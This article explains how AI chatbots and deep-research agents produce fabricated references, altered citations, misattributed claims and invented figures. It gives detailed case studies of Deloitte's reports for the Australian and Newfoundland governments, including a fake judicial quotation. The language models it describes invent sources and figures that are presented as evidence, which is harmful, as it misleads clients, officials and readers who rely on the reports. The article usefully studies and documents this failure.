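# Fabricated sources and statistics in AI-generated research and consultancy reports

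## How AI research reports are made and what counts as fabrication

Fabricated sources and statistics are works that nobody wrote and figures that nobody measured, presented as evidence. They existed before artificial intelligence but have become a recurring problem since people began writing with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and write by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Researchers usually call the models' fabrications "hallucinations". *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) mentions cases in academic papers, US government reports and consultancy work, including Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also mentions cases in court filings.

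### Chatbots and research agents

People use AI to produce reports in one of two ways. In the first, a person writes the report and uses a chatbot for single tasks, such as summarising a document, drafting a paragraph or tidying the bibliography. The person adds each result to the text and so, in principle, knows which passages came from the chatbot. According to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), students and other authors increasingly use models for literature reviews and related-work sections, where fabricated citations are most likely.

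A model can fabricate details even when formatting references, a task that looks clerical and harmless. If it receives a surname and half a title and has no catalogue to consult, it can only fill in plausible volume and page numbers. Many scientists keep their references in a file format called BibTeX. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats formatting references as a separate task, in which a model can either invent a work or corrupt the details of a real one.

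Many chatbots can now also search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes search-augmented models, which use a search engine for a single answer, from deep-research agents, which retrieve material in many steps and then write a long report.

The second way to produce a report with AI is to give a question to a deep-research agent. *QUEST* (2026) describes this type of software as splitting the task into smaller goals, running web queries, examining the results and writing an answer with citations. The user gets a finished report after several minutes and may not have looked at any of its sources. A consultant can also combine the two ways by pasting three pages of an agent's report into a document that is otherwise her own.

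### From the question to the cited report

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these agents, divides their work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, describe it as a loop of planning, searching and summarising that repeats until the report is ready. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) is the most useful developer account of what each step passes to the next. It covers only one company's product as of June 2025, and others may differ.

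The agent starts from the user's question and writes a plan. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. A lead agent breaks this request into smaller tasks and gives them to subagents, which are further language models that work in parallel. Each subagent receives an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. The lead agent also saves the plan to a separate memory, because a model can only process a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Anthropic's system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

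A subagent turns its instruction into search queries. In *DeepPlanner* (2025), for example, a research system's search engine returns ten results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet. The agent has not yet opened any of the pages, but it has a line or two from each that already reads like evidence.

The agent then opens some of the pages. DeepPlanner's browsing tool fetches a page starting from its first segment, summarises what is relevant to the query and saves the summary in a short-term memory. The agent receives only these summaries because the whole page would take up too much of its context window. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), another survey, describes a different agent that uses a second language model to condense the pages, and also stores the pages so that it can consult them again while writing the report.

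After each search, the subagent evaluates the results, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query. When it finishes, it sends condensed findings to the lead agent, which combines them and either starts another round or stops. Each later round therefore builds on summaries from the one before. For example, if a subagent credits a survey to the wrong ministry in an early summary, subagents in the next round may search for that ministry's other surveys. Zhan and colleagues use the term "propagation" for later actions that rest on earlier invented content.

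Anthropic's system then writes the report and adds the citations afterward. A separate citation agent receives the finished report along with the documents and identifies where in the text each citation belongs. Outsiders can't easily establish how commercial products in general connect their links to the pages they visited, and Rao and colleagues say they cannot verify it without access to the internal architecture.

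The record of an agent's plans, searches, readings and interim summaries is called its trajectory. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by the AI agent team of the phone maker OPPO, describes a possible failure at each stage of retrieval, from the first search to the last cross-check. The agent may hardly search and rely on what the model already contains, mishandle what it found, or skip the cross-check. Someone who has only the PDF of the report, without the trajectory, cannot tell which of these failures occurred.

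### A reference is a bundle of parts

*CiteAudit* (2026) defines a reference as a set of fields: title, authors, web address or permanent identifier, place of publication, and year. References to journal articles also include volume, issue and pages. Each field can be plausible, or even correct, on its own when the reference as a whole matches no real publication.

*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an apparently fabricated citation from a 2025 paper on computing education. The citation is to "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", pages 36 to 42 of the proceedings of a 2020 conference. The proceedings are real, but no article in them begins on page 36, and nobody seems to have published anything under that title. The named author, Andrew Luxton-Reilly, is a real scholar in the field and a co-author of *Testing Our Foundations*.

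A reference can also combine real details with false ones. Denny and colleagues found one with a real title, the right conference and a working identifier, but it listed as authors three prominent researchers who had not written the paper. Ansari describes a reference with a valid number from the preprint archive arXiv, which opens a paper with a different title by different people. A reader who clicks on the number sees a real paper and may well check no further.

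Six kinds of failure follow from this, and each takes a different amount of work to detect.

| Failure | What is wrong | What a reader must do to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The work, judgment or page does not exist | Search for the title in several catalogues, then open the named volume at the named page |
| Altered reference | The work exists, but the reference gives a wrong title, author, date, volume or number | Find the publisher's record and compare it field by field |
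| Misattributed claim | The source exists but does not support the sentence that cites it | Open the source and read the relevant passage |
| Invented figure | A number that the text presents as found or measured comes from no source | Trace it to a table, survey or dataset, and if there is none, ask the authors for theirs |
| Hallucinated link | The address is dead and no archive has a copy, so the page probably never existed | Try the address in a browser, then look it up in a web archive |
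| Stale link | The address is dead, but an archive shows that it once worked | Do the same, then read the archived copy |

It is not always clear whether a reference is fabricated or altered. One of Ansari's examples lists nine engineers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume and page numbers. It could be a reference to a real paper with altered details, or to an invented paper attributed to real researchers. A workable test is whether the correct details still lead a reader to one particular work.

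Researchers use different criteria for fabricated references, which affects comparisons between their counts. Zhao and colleagues count only references whose titles do not exist, so they do not count a real title with false authors. Denny and colleagues count that reference as hallucinated because it contains verifiably false information, but they do not count an incomplete reference if the information it gives is correct. The formal definition in *CiteAudit* requires a single authoritative record that matches all the essential fields. Taken literally, this rules out a real article cited with the wrong year, though the definition exempts minor formatting errors.

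Rao and colleagues look up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and treat an address with no copy as hallucinated. But the page may have existed without the archive ever saving it. An archived error page can also make an address that never held anything look as if it once worked. Some sites, especially those of academic publishers, block automated checkers even though the page opens normally for a person.

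### A source that exists and a source that supports the claim

Most quick checks only establish that something exists. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes a first step of this kind, in which the investigators used Crossref, a registry of publications, to check whether each reference's DOI (a permanent identifier) existed, but not yet whether it belonged to the cited work. Even when all the fields match, the reader has only learned that the document exists.

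Whether the document supports the sentence is a separate question with two parts. Anthropic scores its agent's reports on whether the claims match the sources and, separately, on whether the cited sources match the claims. An agent might read a correct unemployment rate on a statistics office's page but cite a newspaper article that never mentions it. Zhan and colleagues count this as misattribution, even if another page that the agent retrieved supports the claim. They reserve "fabrication" for claims with no support anywhere in the recorded evidence, so they apply the word to statements, which could still be true.

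Limiting a system to a known collection of papers helps more with nonexistent sources than with misused real ones. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, points out that it does not prevent sentences that misstate what a real paper says. Zhao and colleagues think that misused real sources are both more common than nonexistent ones and harder to detect. The claim about detection seems right to methodical checkers, because they can use a catalogue to confirm that a title exists but have to read the paper to check whether it has been misused.

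Invented figures are harder to check than invented sources, because a number often comes without a reference and there is no catalogue of true percentages in which to look it up. The OPPO team's list of failures includes made-up methods, data and case narratives. A report with an invented survey can look more rigorous than one with a statement that nothing was found.

### Invention, lying and ordinary error

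The OPPO team calls that failure "strategic content fabrication" and defines it partly by its aim of creating a false impression of credibility. The evidence doesn't establish that aim, because the people and language models who sorted the failures could see only that the content was plausible and unsupported. Lying requires asserting something one believes is false so that someone else will believe it, whereas Ansari compares a language model to a phone's autocomplete, which will fill in a blank with a made-up name or date because it fits the sentence. A trajectory may show that the search found nothing and the report gave a number anyway, which establishes that the number has no source but not that the model meant to deceive. Whoever signed the report may still have been careless or dishonest, however the software works.

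People also make mistakes in references without using AI. *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, by Han, Manoharan and colleagues, lists misspelled names, missing page numbers and wrong years as the usual ones. Denny and colleagues found that most of the references they first suspected were not fabricated, and that often the paper had printed the reference correctly but the publisher's database had garbled it. Some errors could have come from either a person or a language model, such as a reference in their collection that omits two of a paper's six authors from the middle of the list.

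### What a finished text reveals about AI use

A nonexistent reference does not prove that the writer who cited it used AI. In 2017, years before the first popular chatbots, Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* reported on a made-up article with almost 400 citations. The article was sample text in a template for authors, some of whom had apparently failed to replace it.

False references also spread by copying. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of one false reference, which combines the names of two real scholars, Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, with a plausible title. Williamson has found multiple citations of a nonexistent article under his name, and the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) reports that he describes it as having a "life of its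 own". Zhao and colleagues find that nonexistent works appear as separate entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic literature, once other papers have cited them. Even an author who has never used a chatbot can therefore copy a false reference from there. Ansari traces another false reference to the first version of an earlier preprint, and suspects that a model learned it from that text and reproduced it.

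Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* says only that fake references "can be a sign" of AI use. Several in one document that credit real scholars with articles they never wrote are a stronger sign than a single wrong year. Leftover placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname" are weaker evidence than they seem, because a person who forgot to finish an entry would leave them too.

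In a large collection of papers, researchers can estimate how many references that match no known work are due to AI. Zhao and colleagues treat the share of such references before language models came into wide use as the normal level of human and database error, and attribute the later excess to AI. The estimate is valid only if ordinary error stayed roughly constant, and it does not identify which individual references a model invented.

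A clean bibliography proves just as little, since a careful author may have corrected the model's mistakes. Readers normally cannot tell from the text whether the author used a chatbot for the bibliography or an agent for the entire report. To find out, they need some record of how the document was made, such as an admission by its authors, a saved conversation or a trajectory. In an experiment, the researchers already know because they ran the system themselves.

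## Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government

Under freedom-of-information law, two government departments have released emails and letters about Deloitte's 2025 review of Australia's welfare penalties. The documents include Deloitte's explanation of how its staff used AI.

### The commission

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules and a computer system that automatically penalise jobseekers who don't meet the requirements of their benefits. In December 2024 it hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to find out whether the system was working as intended. According to a letter from Deloitte released by the Department of Finance (2025), the firm was to compare the system's code with the legislation and policy behind it and deliver two documents. The shorter one, the Statement of Assurance, is dated 18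 June 2025, and the 237-page Final Report is dated 4 July.

The fee was just under $440,000 (amounts are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise). Many press accounts say the department published the review in July, but its secretary, Natalie James, gave the date as 14 August in a statement that Region (2025) quoted.

Deloitte could not assure the government that the framework operates lawfully. The Australian Council of Social Service used this finding in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* to demand that the government scrap the framework. Some of the legal sources Deloitte cited were later found not to exist, which is more serious in a review of whether the government was obeying the law than it would be in, say, a market forecast.

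### The errors that the press found

On 22 August 2025 a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked about four works in the report's footnotes, writing that the query came from a welfare academic, according to a file of emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, says he alerted the media. He told the Associated Press that he had noticed one book first (*Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, on Castanet).

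The book was *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State: A Study of Centrelink* (Centrelink is the agency that pays benefits). The report names Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at Rudge's university, as the author, and lists the book as published by Federation Press in 2021. Rudge had never heard of it and thought the title sounded outside her field. Crawford confirmed to the journalist that the book doesn't exist. Six footnotes in the Final Report cite it, each with exact page numbers, such as 47–9 and 122–5. A footnote in the Statement of Assurance also cites it.

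A second book attributed to Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*, does not exist either. She has published blog posts with similar titles and a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* (2017). The department's staff later thought the false title was an error for the 2017 book, but Deloitte replaced it with a collection of essays that Crawford co-edited in 2020. Since the department and Deloitte matched the same footnote to different books, its details don't identify any particular work, so the reference is fabricated rather than altered from a real one.

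The report also cites an article by Carolyn Adams, "Choice, Responsibility and the Regulation of Behaviour", starting on page 417 of a 2012 issue of the *University of New South Wales Law Journal*. The department's staff looked for the article and noted that it does not exist.

Terry Carney's article, by contrast, is real. It appeared in the *Journal of Social Security Law* in 2024 as "Automation and conditionality: towards 'virtual' social security?" The report gives the right journal, year, volume and issue but calls the article "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State". Deloitte also cited Carney in support of a recommendation to rebuild the system from modular parts, but according to the journalist he argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", or tying benefits too rigidly to conditions.

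Deloitte replied the same day that the conflict was "largely academic". It argued that modular software would leave more room for human judgement and complicated cases than the existing system does, which is the kind of flexibility Carney wants. This may well be a good argument for modular software, but Deloitte did not point to any passage in which Carney makes it, and both descriptions of his article suggest that he was writing about welfare conditions rather than software design. On that evidence, Deloitte misattributed the footnoted claim as well as altering the reference.

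Five days later the journalist sent a second list of errors, this time about a court case. The government had earlier abandoned robodebt, an automated scheme for raising debts against welfare recipients. Deanna Amato, one of the recipients, had challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and Deloitte's report summarised her case. According to the report, a "Justice Davis" had said in paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judgment that "the burden rests on the decision-maker" to be satisfied that a debt is owed.

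The judge's name is Davies. The orders Davies made on 27 November 2019, with the consent of both sides, contain no such sentence and have no paragraph 25 or 26. Another quotation in the report was genuine but came from paragraph 9, not paragraph 30. In three places Deloitte also cited the case as number 1019 of the Federal Court's judgments for 2021, which is *CKL21 v Minister for Home Affairs*, an unrelated migration case.

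### Deloitte's explanation

Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance on 2 September, saying that staff had used generative AI for "publishing related tasks" at the end of the project, before it delivered the two documents. They had used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own platform, MyAssist, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

For one of the tasks, which concerned the footnotes, staff gave the tools the complete list of sources and the draft citations, and prompted them to "complete" the citations according to a style guide. For the other, staff pasted in a summary of the Amato case they had already prepared and asked for a shorter one. Deloitte said its investigation confirmed that the tools had produced the errors in the footnotes and reference list.

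A language model asked to complete a citation may fill any gaps with plausible details, which accounts well for the altered references. The footnote for Carney's article gives the correct journal, volume and issue but the wrong title. Another footnote cites a real article on accounting by Miklos A. Vasarhelyi and Michael G. Alles, but calls them Michael A. Vasarhelyi and Miklos A. Alles and changes the second half of the title. Both articles are still recognisable from the footnotes.

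References to works that don't exist at all are harder to explain. Deloitte's first letter to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, sent on the evening of 22 August, lists a replacement for each false reference. This allows a rough test of whether a tool had garbled real sources. If it had, each replacement should be the real source and have much in common with the false version.

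| Reference in the July report | Deloitte's replacement | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (Federation Press, 2021) | Bennett Moses, Boughey and Crawford, "Laws for Machines and Machine-made Laws", a chapter in *The Automated State* (Federation Press, 2021) | One author, the publisher and the year |
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (Federation Press, 2021) | Boughey and Crawford (editors), *Interpreting Executive Power* (Federation Press, 2020) | One name and the publisher |
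| Adams, "Choice, Responsibility and the Regulation of Behaviour", *University of New South Wales Law Journal* (2012) | Adams, "One office, three champions?", *Australian Journal of Administrative Law* (2014), plus an article by Baldwin and Black | The author |
| Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State", *Journal of Social Security Law* (2024) | Carney, "Automation and conditionality", in the same issue | Everything except the title and page details |

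Deloitte's account is possible for the first of Crawford's supposed books. If a draft footnote said only "Crawford, Federation Press, 2021", a model could have turned a chapter she co-wrote into a book. The page numbers make this less likely, because the six footnotes refer to pages between 45 and 125, a wider range than a single chapter usually fills. The replacement footnotes give no page numbers. Either a tool invented the original page numbers too, or they came from something other than this chapter.

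The account is weak in Adams's case. Her real article is about the structure of the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which has no obvious connection to the behaviour of people on benefits. Deloitte introduced it with "Cf", which lawyers use to invite a comparison rather than to claim direct support. Whoever wrote the original sentence probably did not have this article in mind.

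If the source list was complete, as Deloitte said, then either the false works were already on it or the tools added them. If they were already on the list, something went wrong before the citations were formatted. If the tools added them, comparing the finished footnotes with the list would have exposed them in an hour or two. Deloitte's letter did not include the list, the draft citations or the prompts, which could show which of these happened.

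The same uncertainty applies to the invented quotation. A model that shortens a passage can turn a paraphrase into a quotation. If that happened here, the model also either added the paragraph numbers or copied them from the summary that staff had prepared, and only that summary would show which.

Two other footnotes suggest that somebody used a chatbot for more than formatting. In each, the web address runs straight into the website's name, a plus sign and a number. This looks like the label that ChatGPT attaches to sources when it searches the web, so somebody probably copied the addresses from one of its answers. Both footnotes refer to real government documents. They don't show that the chatbot chose the sources, because it could also have looked up the addresses when asked to complete a citation. According to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*,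 which summarises an article in *The Guardian*, a later Deloitte report for that state also had a web address containing a trace of ChatGPT.

### The tool that the corrected report discloses

Separately, Deloitte used AI with the department's permission to help analyse the computer code behind the penalties. It had proposed several uses of generative AI in the review and outlined their risks, and the department agreed to this one after an internal assessment. The reviewers used a set of tools based on a language model. The department held the licence for the tools and ran them in its own cloud account.

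The corrected report discloses this tool and, according to Information Age, describes its purpose as assessing whether "system code state can be mapped to business requirements", that is, whether the code does what the rules require. Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* quotes the model's name, Azure OpenAI GPT-4o. Journalists naturally connected the disclosure with the fabricated references. Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI in the report's "creation", and the Associated Press that it had used the system "in writing the report".

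The agreed code tool and MyAssist are easy to confuse because both use GPT-4o through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In its letter of 2 September, Deloitte attributed the false citations to the tools its staff used for the footnotes, not to the code analysis. When the firm listed its changes to the report for the department on 26 September, it mentioned a new passage on the agreed code tool but none on MyAssist or ChatGPT. Readers of the corrected version therefore did not learn about the tools Deloitte held responsible until the letters were released.

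### Warnings before publication

The department noticed problems with the footnotes before it received the final version. On 1 July an assistant director sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes. Three links led to a "page not found" message, and the rest had stray spaces in the address. The schedule left little time for anything except formatting. The department was to send its last comments by the end of 2 July, Deloitte was to deal with them and remove the "draft" watermark on 3 July, and the report was due on 4 July.

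The dead links on the list were a reason to check the report's other sources, but they would not have led anybody directly to the invented ones. All 11 footnotes cite documents that exist, if the footnote numbers stayed the same in the final version, as the matching addresses suggest. The works attributed to Crawford and Adams had no web addresses, so somebody would have had to search for the titles.

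Deloitte had two and a half weeks to do so. The second footnote of the 18 June Statement of Assurance already cited the nonexistent study of Centrelink. In the letter of 2 September, the firm said all team members had received training in the limits of generative AI and in checking its output against source materials. It said staff had reviewed the tools' output and corrected some of the errors but not all.

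Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, gave a less favourable description six weeks later. In the firm's *Apology* (2025), dated 14 October, she accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". Both letters could be accurate if somebody checked the footnotes but not in the way the firm's rules required. For example, a person who checks only a citation's punctuation can miss that the book does not exist.

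### The department's own check

After the first press query, the department's staff went through each reference in both documents. In their table, they marked 46 of the 140 entries for the Final Report and 13 of the 45 for the Statement of Assurance as "Review required".

Not all 59 entries are fabrications. Several concern a risk policy that the government had updated since the date in the footnote, and others concern a missing co-author or a slightly wrong date. For about 20 of the 46, staff could not find the source as cited or wrote that it doesn't exist. Many of these are the repeated citations of Crawford and Carney, but the list also includes papers that the report attributes to the welfare scholar Peter Whiteford, the software engineer Björn Regnell and the legal theorist Roger Brownsword. The press query of 22 August had mentioned none of these papers. Failing to find a paper doesn't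 prove that nobody wrote it. Staff also noted that one footnote cites a range of sections that the Social Security (Administration) Act doesn't contain.

The table also contains errors. Staff marked a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman as wrongly numbered in some footnotes and as accurate in others, although the number was the same each time. They also accepted references that placed one article by Carney in two different journals, the *Monash University Law Review* and the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*. Unless the article appeared in both, one of those references is wrong. An "Accurate" mark means only that the source exists with roughly the right details. Staff gave it even to interview notes that Deloitte held on file, and they did not record whether any source supported the sentence that cited it.

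Other people's totals are lower or vaguer. Rudge told the Associated Press that he had found up to 20 errors, and Region reported that more than a dozen had been removed. Part of the difference comes from how they count, because one invented book cited in six footnotes can be one error or six. When it put the corrected version online, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". That description is hard to reconcile with the department's own table or with Deloitte's list of changes, which also included a revised summary of the Amato case.

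Deloitte revised both documents after what it called a comprehensive independent review under its chief risk officer, and delivered them on 26 September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the corrected Final Report on 3 October. According to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026), another version replaced it on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections".

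### What Deloitte told its client

Deloitte's first responses understated the problem. In a draft press statement sent to the department on the afternoon of 22 August, it said that the content of each cited article was accurate and that "a few titles did not fully match". That might describe Carney's article, but not the cited books, which Crawford had never written. A senior official replied that she could not comment on the statement or approve it.

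In its formal letter that evening, Deloitte wrote that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the report's substance. Deloitte did not mention AI in the letter. The questions about "Justice Davis" arrived five days later and concerned the report's main text.

The main dispute was over whether Deloitte had told its client what caused the errors. Deloitte told the Department of Finance on 2 September that it had informed the client of "the nature and cause of the errors". Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, denied this in a letter of 8 September (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025, second file). She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never told the department that generative AI was the cause, and she asked the firm to correct its statement in writing. She also wrote that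 Deloitte had admitted its staff had not followed the firm's own policy on telling clients about the use of AI.

The surviving letters support Rishniw. Deloitte later conceded that it had not initially admitted its use of AI to the client department, according to the *Australian Financial Review*'s *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). This concession leaves little reason to think that Deloitte gave an oral explanation on 22 August, which would not have appeared in the emails.

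Deloitte apologised for "any inconvenience caused" in a letter on 22 August. On 9 October James told a Senate committee that the firm had failed to apologise. Gorton apologised to the department and the whole government in a letter on 14 October. In December James corrected her evidence to take account of the August letter.

### How much Deloitte repaid

In her letter of 8 September, Rishniw asked Deloitte to refund the last instalment of its fee, $97,587.11 including tax. She argued that the payment depended on a final report of professional quality, which the department had not received. Deloitte agreed, but when the refund became public in early October, the department at first would not disclose the amount.

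The Department of Finance confirmed the refund at a Senate hearing on 8 October. According to The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), officials said Deloitte had refunded $97,587. This is about 22% of the fee. The *Australian Financial Review* later rounded the amount to $98,000, which Compliance Week's *AI hallucinations in Deloitte Australia report highlight important role for compliance* converts to almost US$64,000.

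The Associated Press reported that Deloitte would partially refund "440,000 Australian dollars ($290,000)". The amount in brackets is the whole fee in US dollars, though a hurried reader could mistake it for the refund, which was much smaller. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) gives nearly the same conversion, with a fee of $439,000 (US$289,000).

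In December 2025, after the refund, the Department of Finance was still investigating whether Deloitte had breached the code of conduct for government suppliers. Officials said they could seek more money if it had. The department had written to ask every federal agency that had engaged Deloitte in the past year about the quality of the firm's work. By then Deloitte had also faced questions about a report for a Canadian province. The partner responsible for the Australian review was leaving the firm. James told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check the AI tools' output, but she didn't know how many employees were involved.

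### Whether the findings stand

Deloitte has maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its conclusions. In a note at the front of the corrected *Statement of Assurance* (2025), the firm wrote that the updates "in no way impact or affect" the findings and recommendations. The department said much the same in public, but Rishniw had privately warned Deloitte that the errors risked undermining "the substance and credibility" of its analysis.

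Deloitte's claim is reasonable for a large part of the review. The reviewers examined the system's code, interviewed people and read internal documents, and a false reference to a law journal does not affect whether the code matches the legislation. Some outside evidence also supports the claim. According to the Greens, a separate report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of more than 1,000 people over two years. The party wanted Deloitte to return the whole fee, yet it relied on the review when it called for an end to payment suspensions.

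A critic quoted in an *Australian Financial Review* article, copied in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), objected to the code analysis. He said that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done "the core analysis", and he called the method flawed and originally undisclosed. The July report did not disclose it to readers, but the department had known about it and agreed to it. The invented footnotes are not evidence that the code analysis was wrong, since they came from different tools used for a different job. But they remove one reason for trusting the analysis without checking it. Deloitte said that staff had reviewed the output of both the code tool and MyAssist, and the review of the footnotes had plainly failed.

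Other findings depend more heavily on published sources. Joseph Brookes, in *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*, identified the review's international comparison as one of its most striking results. In the department's table, the footnotes on Denmark and the Netherlands refer to real publications, but staff could not find the article cited on Sweden. That is a better record than that of the report's Australian legal sources, but the publications must also support the comparison.

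Rudge told the Associated Press that he considered the misquoting of a judge more serious than the false academic works, because the report was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law. A lawyer might well agree with the sentence that Deloitte attributed to "Justice Davis", but officials who relied on it would have believed that a court had said it, and they might have repeated it in legal advice or in another case. Deloitte's assurance that the correction did not change its recommendations does not address this problem, because the false statement of what the court had said was part of what the government had paid for.

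Deborah O'Neill, a Labor senator who had served on an inquiry into consulting firms, was more concerned about who had done the work than about individual findings. She said that Deloitte had "a human intelligence problem" and called the partial refund a partial apology. Her point holds even if every recommendation is sound, because the department had paid for expert judgement backed by evidence, and nobody had exercised that judgement in several footnotes. But a chatbot could not simply have replaced the code review and the interviews, so her point does not support her joke that a ChatGPT subscription would have served the government better.

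The corrected footnotes provide more direct evidence of how the authors worked. Rudge noticed that Deloitte had in some places replaced one invented reference with five, six, seven or eight real ones. He concluded that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. He also described the academic works in the first version as "tokens of legitimacy", which the authors had cited but not read.

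A more generous explanation is that the authors knew the field well, wrote down what they took to be common knowledge and left the references for later. When a false reference was discovered, they could have replaced it with several real works that supported the same point, leaving the claim better supported than before. The extra references therefore don't show that any claim is false. Even so, the authors would have made the claim before finding sources for it, and a reader who took the original footnote as its basis was mistaken.

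It also weakens the reassurance in Deloitte's note. If a conclusion never depended on the works in its footnotes, replacing them all would leave it unchanged. Dated drafts could show which sources, if any, the authors were using when they wrote each passage, but the released correspondence contains none.

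## Invented references in government papers and academic articles

Less than two months after Deloitte's Australian refund became public, a journalist found invented references in a report that the firm's Canadian branch had written for Newfoundland and Labrador. It was the province's second such case that autumn. Less information is public than in Australia, and it comes mainly from statements to the press. It is fairly clear which references were false, but much less clear how they got into the report.

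### Deloitte's health plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

The province, which is short of nurses and doctors, hired Deloitte to help plan its health workforce. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025), a press release of 29 May, lists staffing projections for 21 occupations over ten years and more than 100 recommendations. The plan is 526 pages long. Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that the province paid nearly C$1.6 million for it in eight instalments.

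Justin Brake identified at least four references in a Deloitte healthcare report to papers that do not exist or that he could not find (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, The Independent, 22 November 2025). Deloitte had used them to support claims about recruitment strategies, financial incentives, virtual care and the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on health workers.

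Deloitte wrote that financial incentives cost less in the medium and long term than recruiting and training new employees. It cited "The cost-effectiveness of a rural retention program for registered nurses in Canada", supposedly co-written by Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor at the University of Northern British Columbia. MacLeod told Brake that the citation was false. Her team had studied rural and remote nursing, but it had never analysed cost-effectiveness or had the financial data to do so.

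Deloitte also wrote that recruiting locally is typically the most cost-effective strategy, since it avoids relocation packages and can reduce turnover and training costs. It cited "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada". Gail Tomblin Murphy of Dalhousie University, one of the seven named authors, said the paper "does not exist". She had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. But she and some of the others had worked on the economics of recruitment, so anyone who looked up the names would have found real experts on roughly the right subject.

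The third reference is to an article in the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy* on respiratory therapists' workload and stress during the pandemic. Deloitte's link opens a real article on the journal's website, but on a different subject, so testing only whether the link worked would not have caught the false reference. The society that owns the journal later confirmed that it had never published the cited article, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*.

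All three titles closely restate the claims they support. A sentence about the cost-effectiveness of local recruitment cites a paper on the cost-effectiveness of local recruitment, and a sentence about therapists' workload and stress cites a paper on exactly that. Real research seldom matches a consultant's sentence so closely. The most likely explanation is that somebody wrote the sentences first and then asked a chatbot for sources, though only the drafts or prompts could confirm this.

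Deloitte's account is compatible with that. By the evening of the day Brake's article appeared, the firm had acknowledged to the health department that the four citations were incorrect and had promised to review the rest, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. Three days later, an unnamed spokesperson said AI had not written the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". The spokesperson said the firm would make "a small number of citation corrections" and that these would not affect the findings.

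Deloitte admitted that staff used AI for references, but it did not name the tool, as it had in the Australian case, or say outright that AI had helped with the citations it was correcting. "Support" could mean finding a source, filling in its details or checking it.

The invented references may also have affected the findings. Few people would need a citation to believe that respiratory therapists had a hard pandemic, but judging whether local recruitment or retention bonuses save money requires figures, and MacLeod's team had none. If the plan's writers had searched honestly and found no such study, they would have known that this part of their advice rested on general reasoning. The province would have wanted to know that too, since it has to decide where to spend its recruitment budget.

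The province's new premier, Tony Wakeham, responded by promising guidelines on AI in the public service. The head of the nurses' union, Yvette Coffey, said the fee could have paid for 14 full-time nursing positions for a year, CTV News reported. Deloitte did not answer The Independent's questions about a refund. It was already the province's preferred bidder for a second study, on how many nurses and other care staff are needed in hospitals and care homes, and the province has since published it with 21 recommendations, according to NTV's *Provincial government releases core staffing review*.

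### The province's Education Accord

The earlier case concerned the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for the province's schools, colleges and universities. Two education professors at Memorial University, Karen Goodnough and Anne Burke, led the work for 18 months. The accord cost more than C$755,000, and the province published it in August 2025. The following month, the public broadcaster Radio-Canada found that at least 15 of its roughly 450 references were to sources that do not exist.

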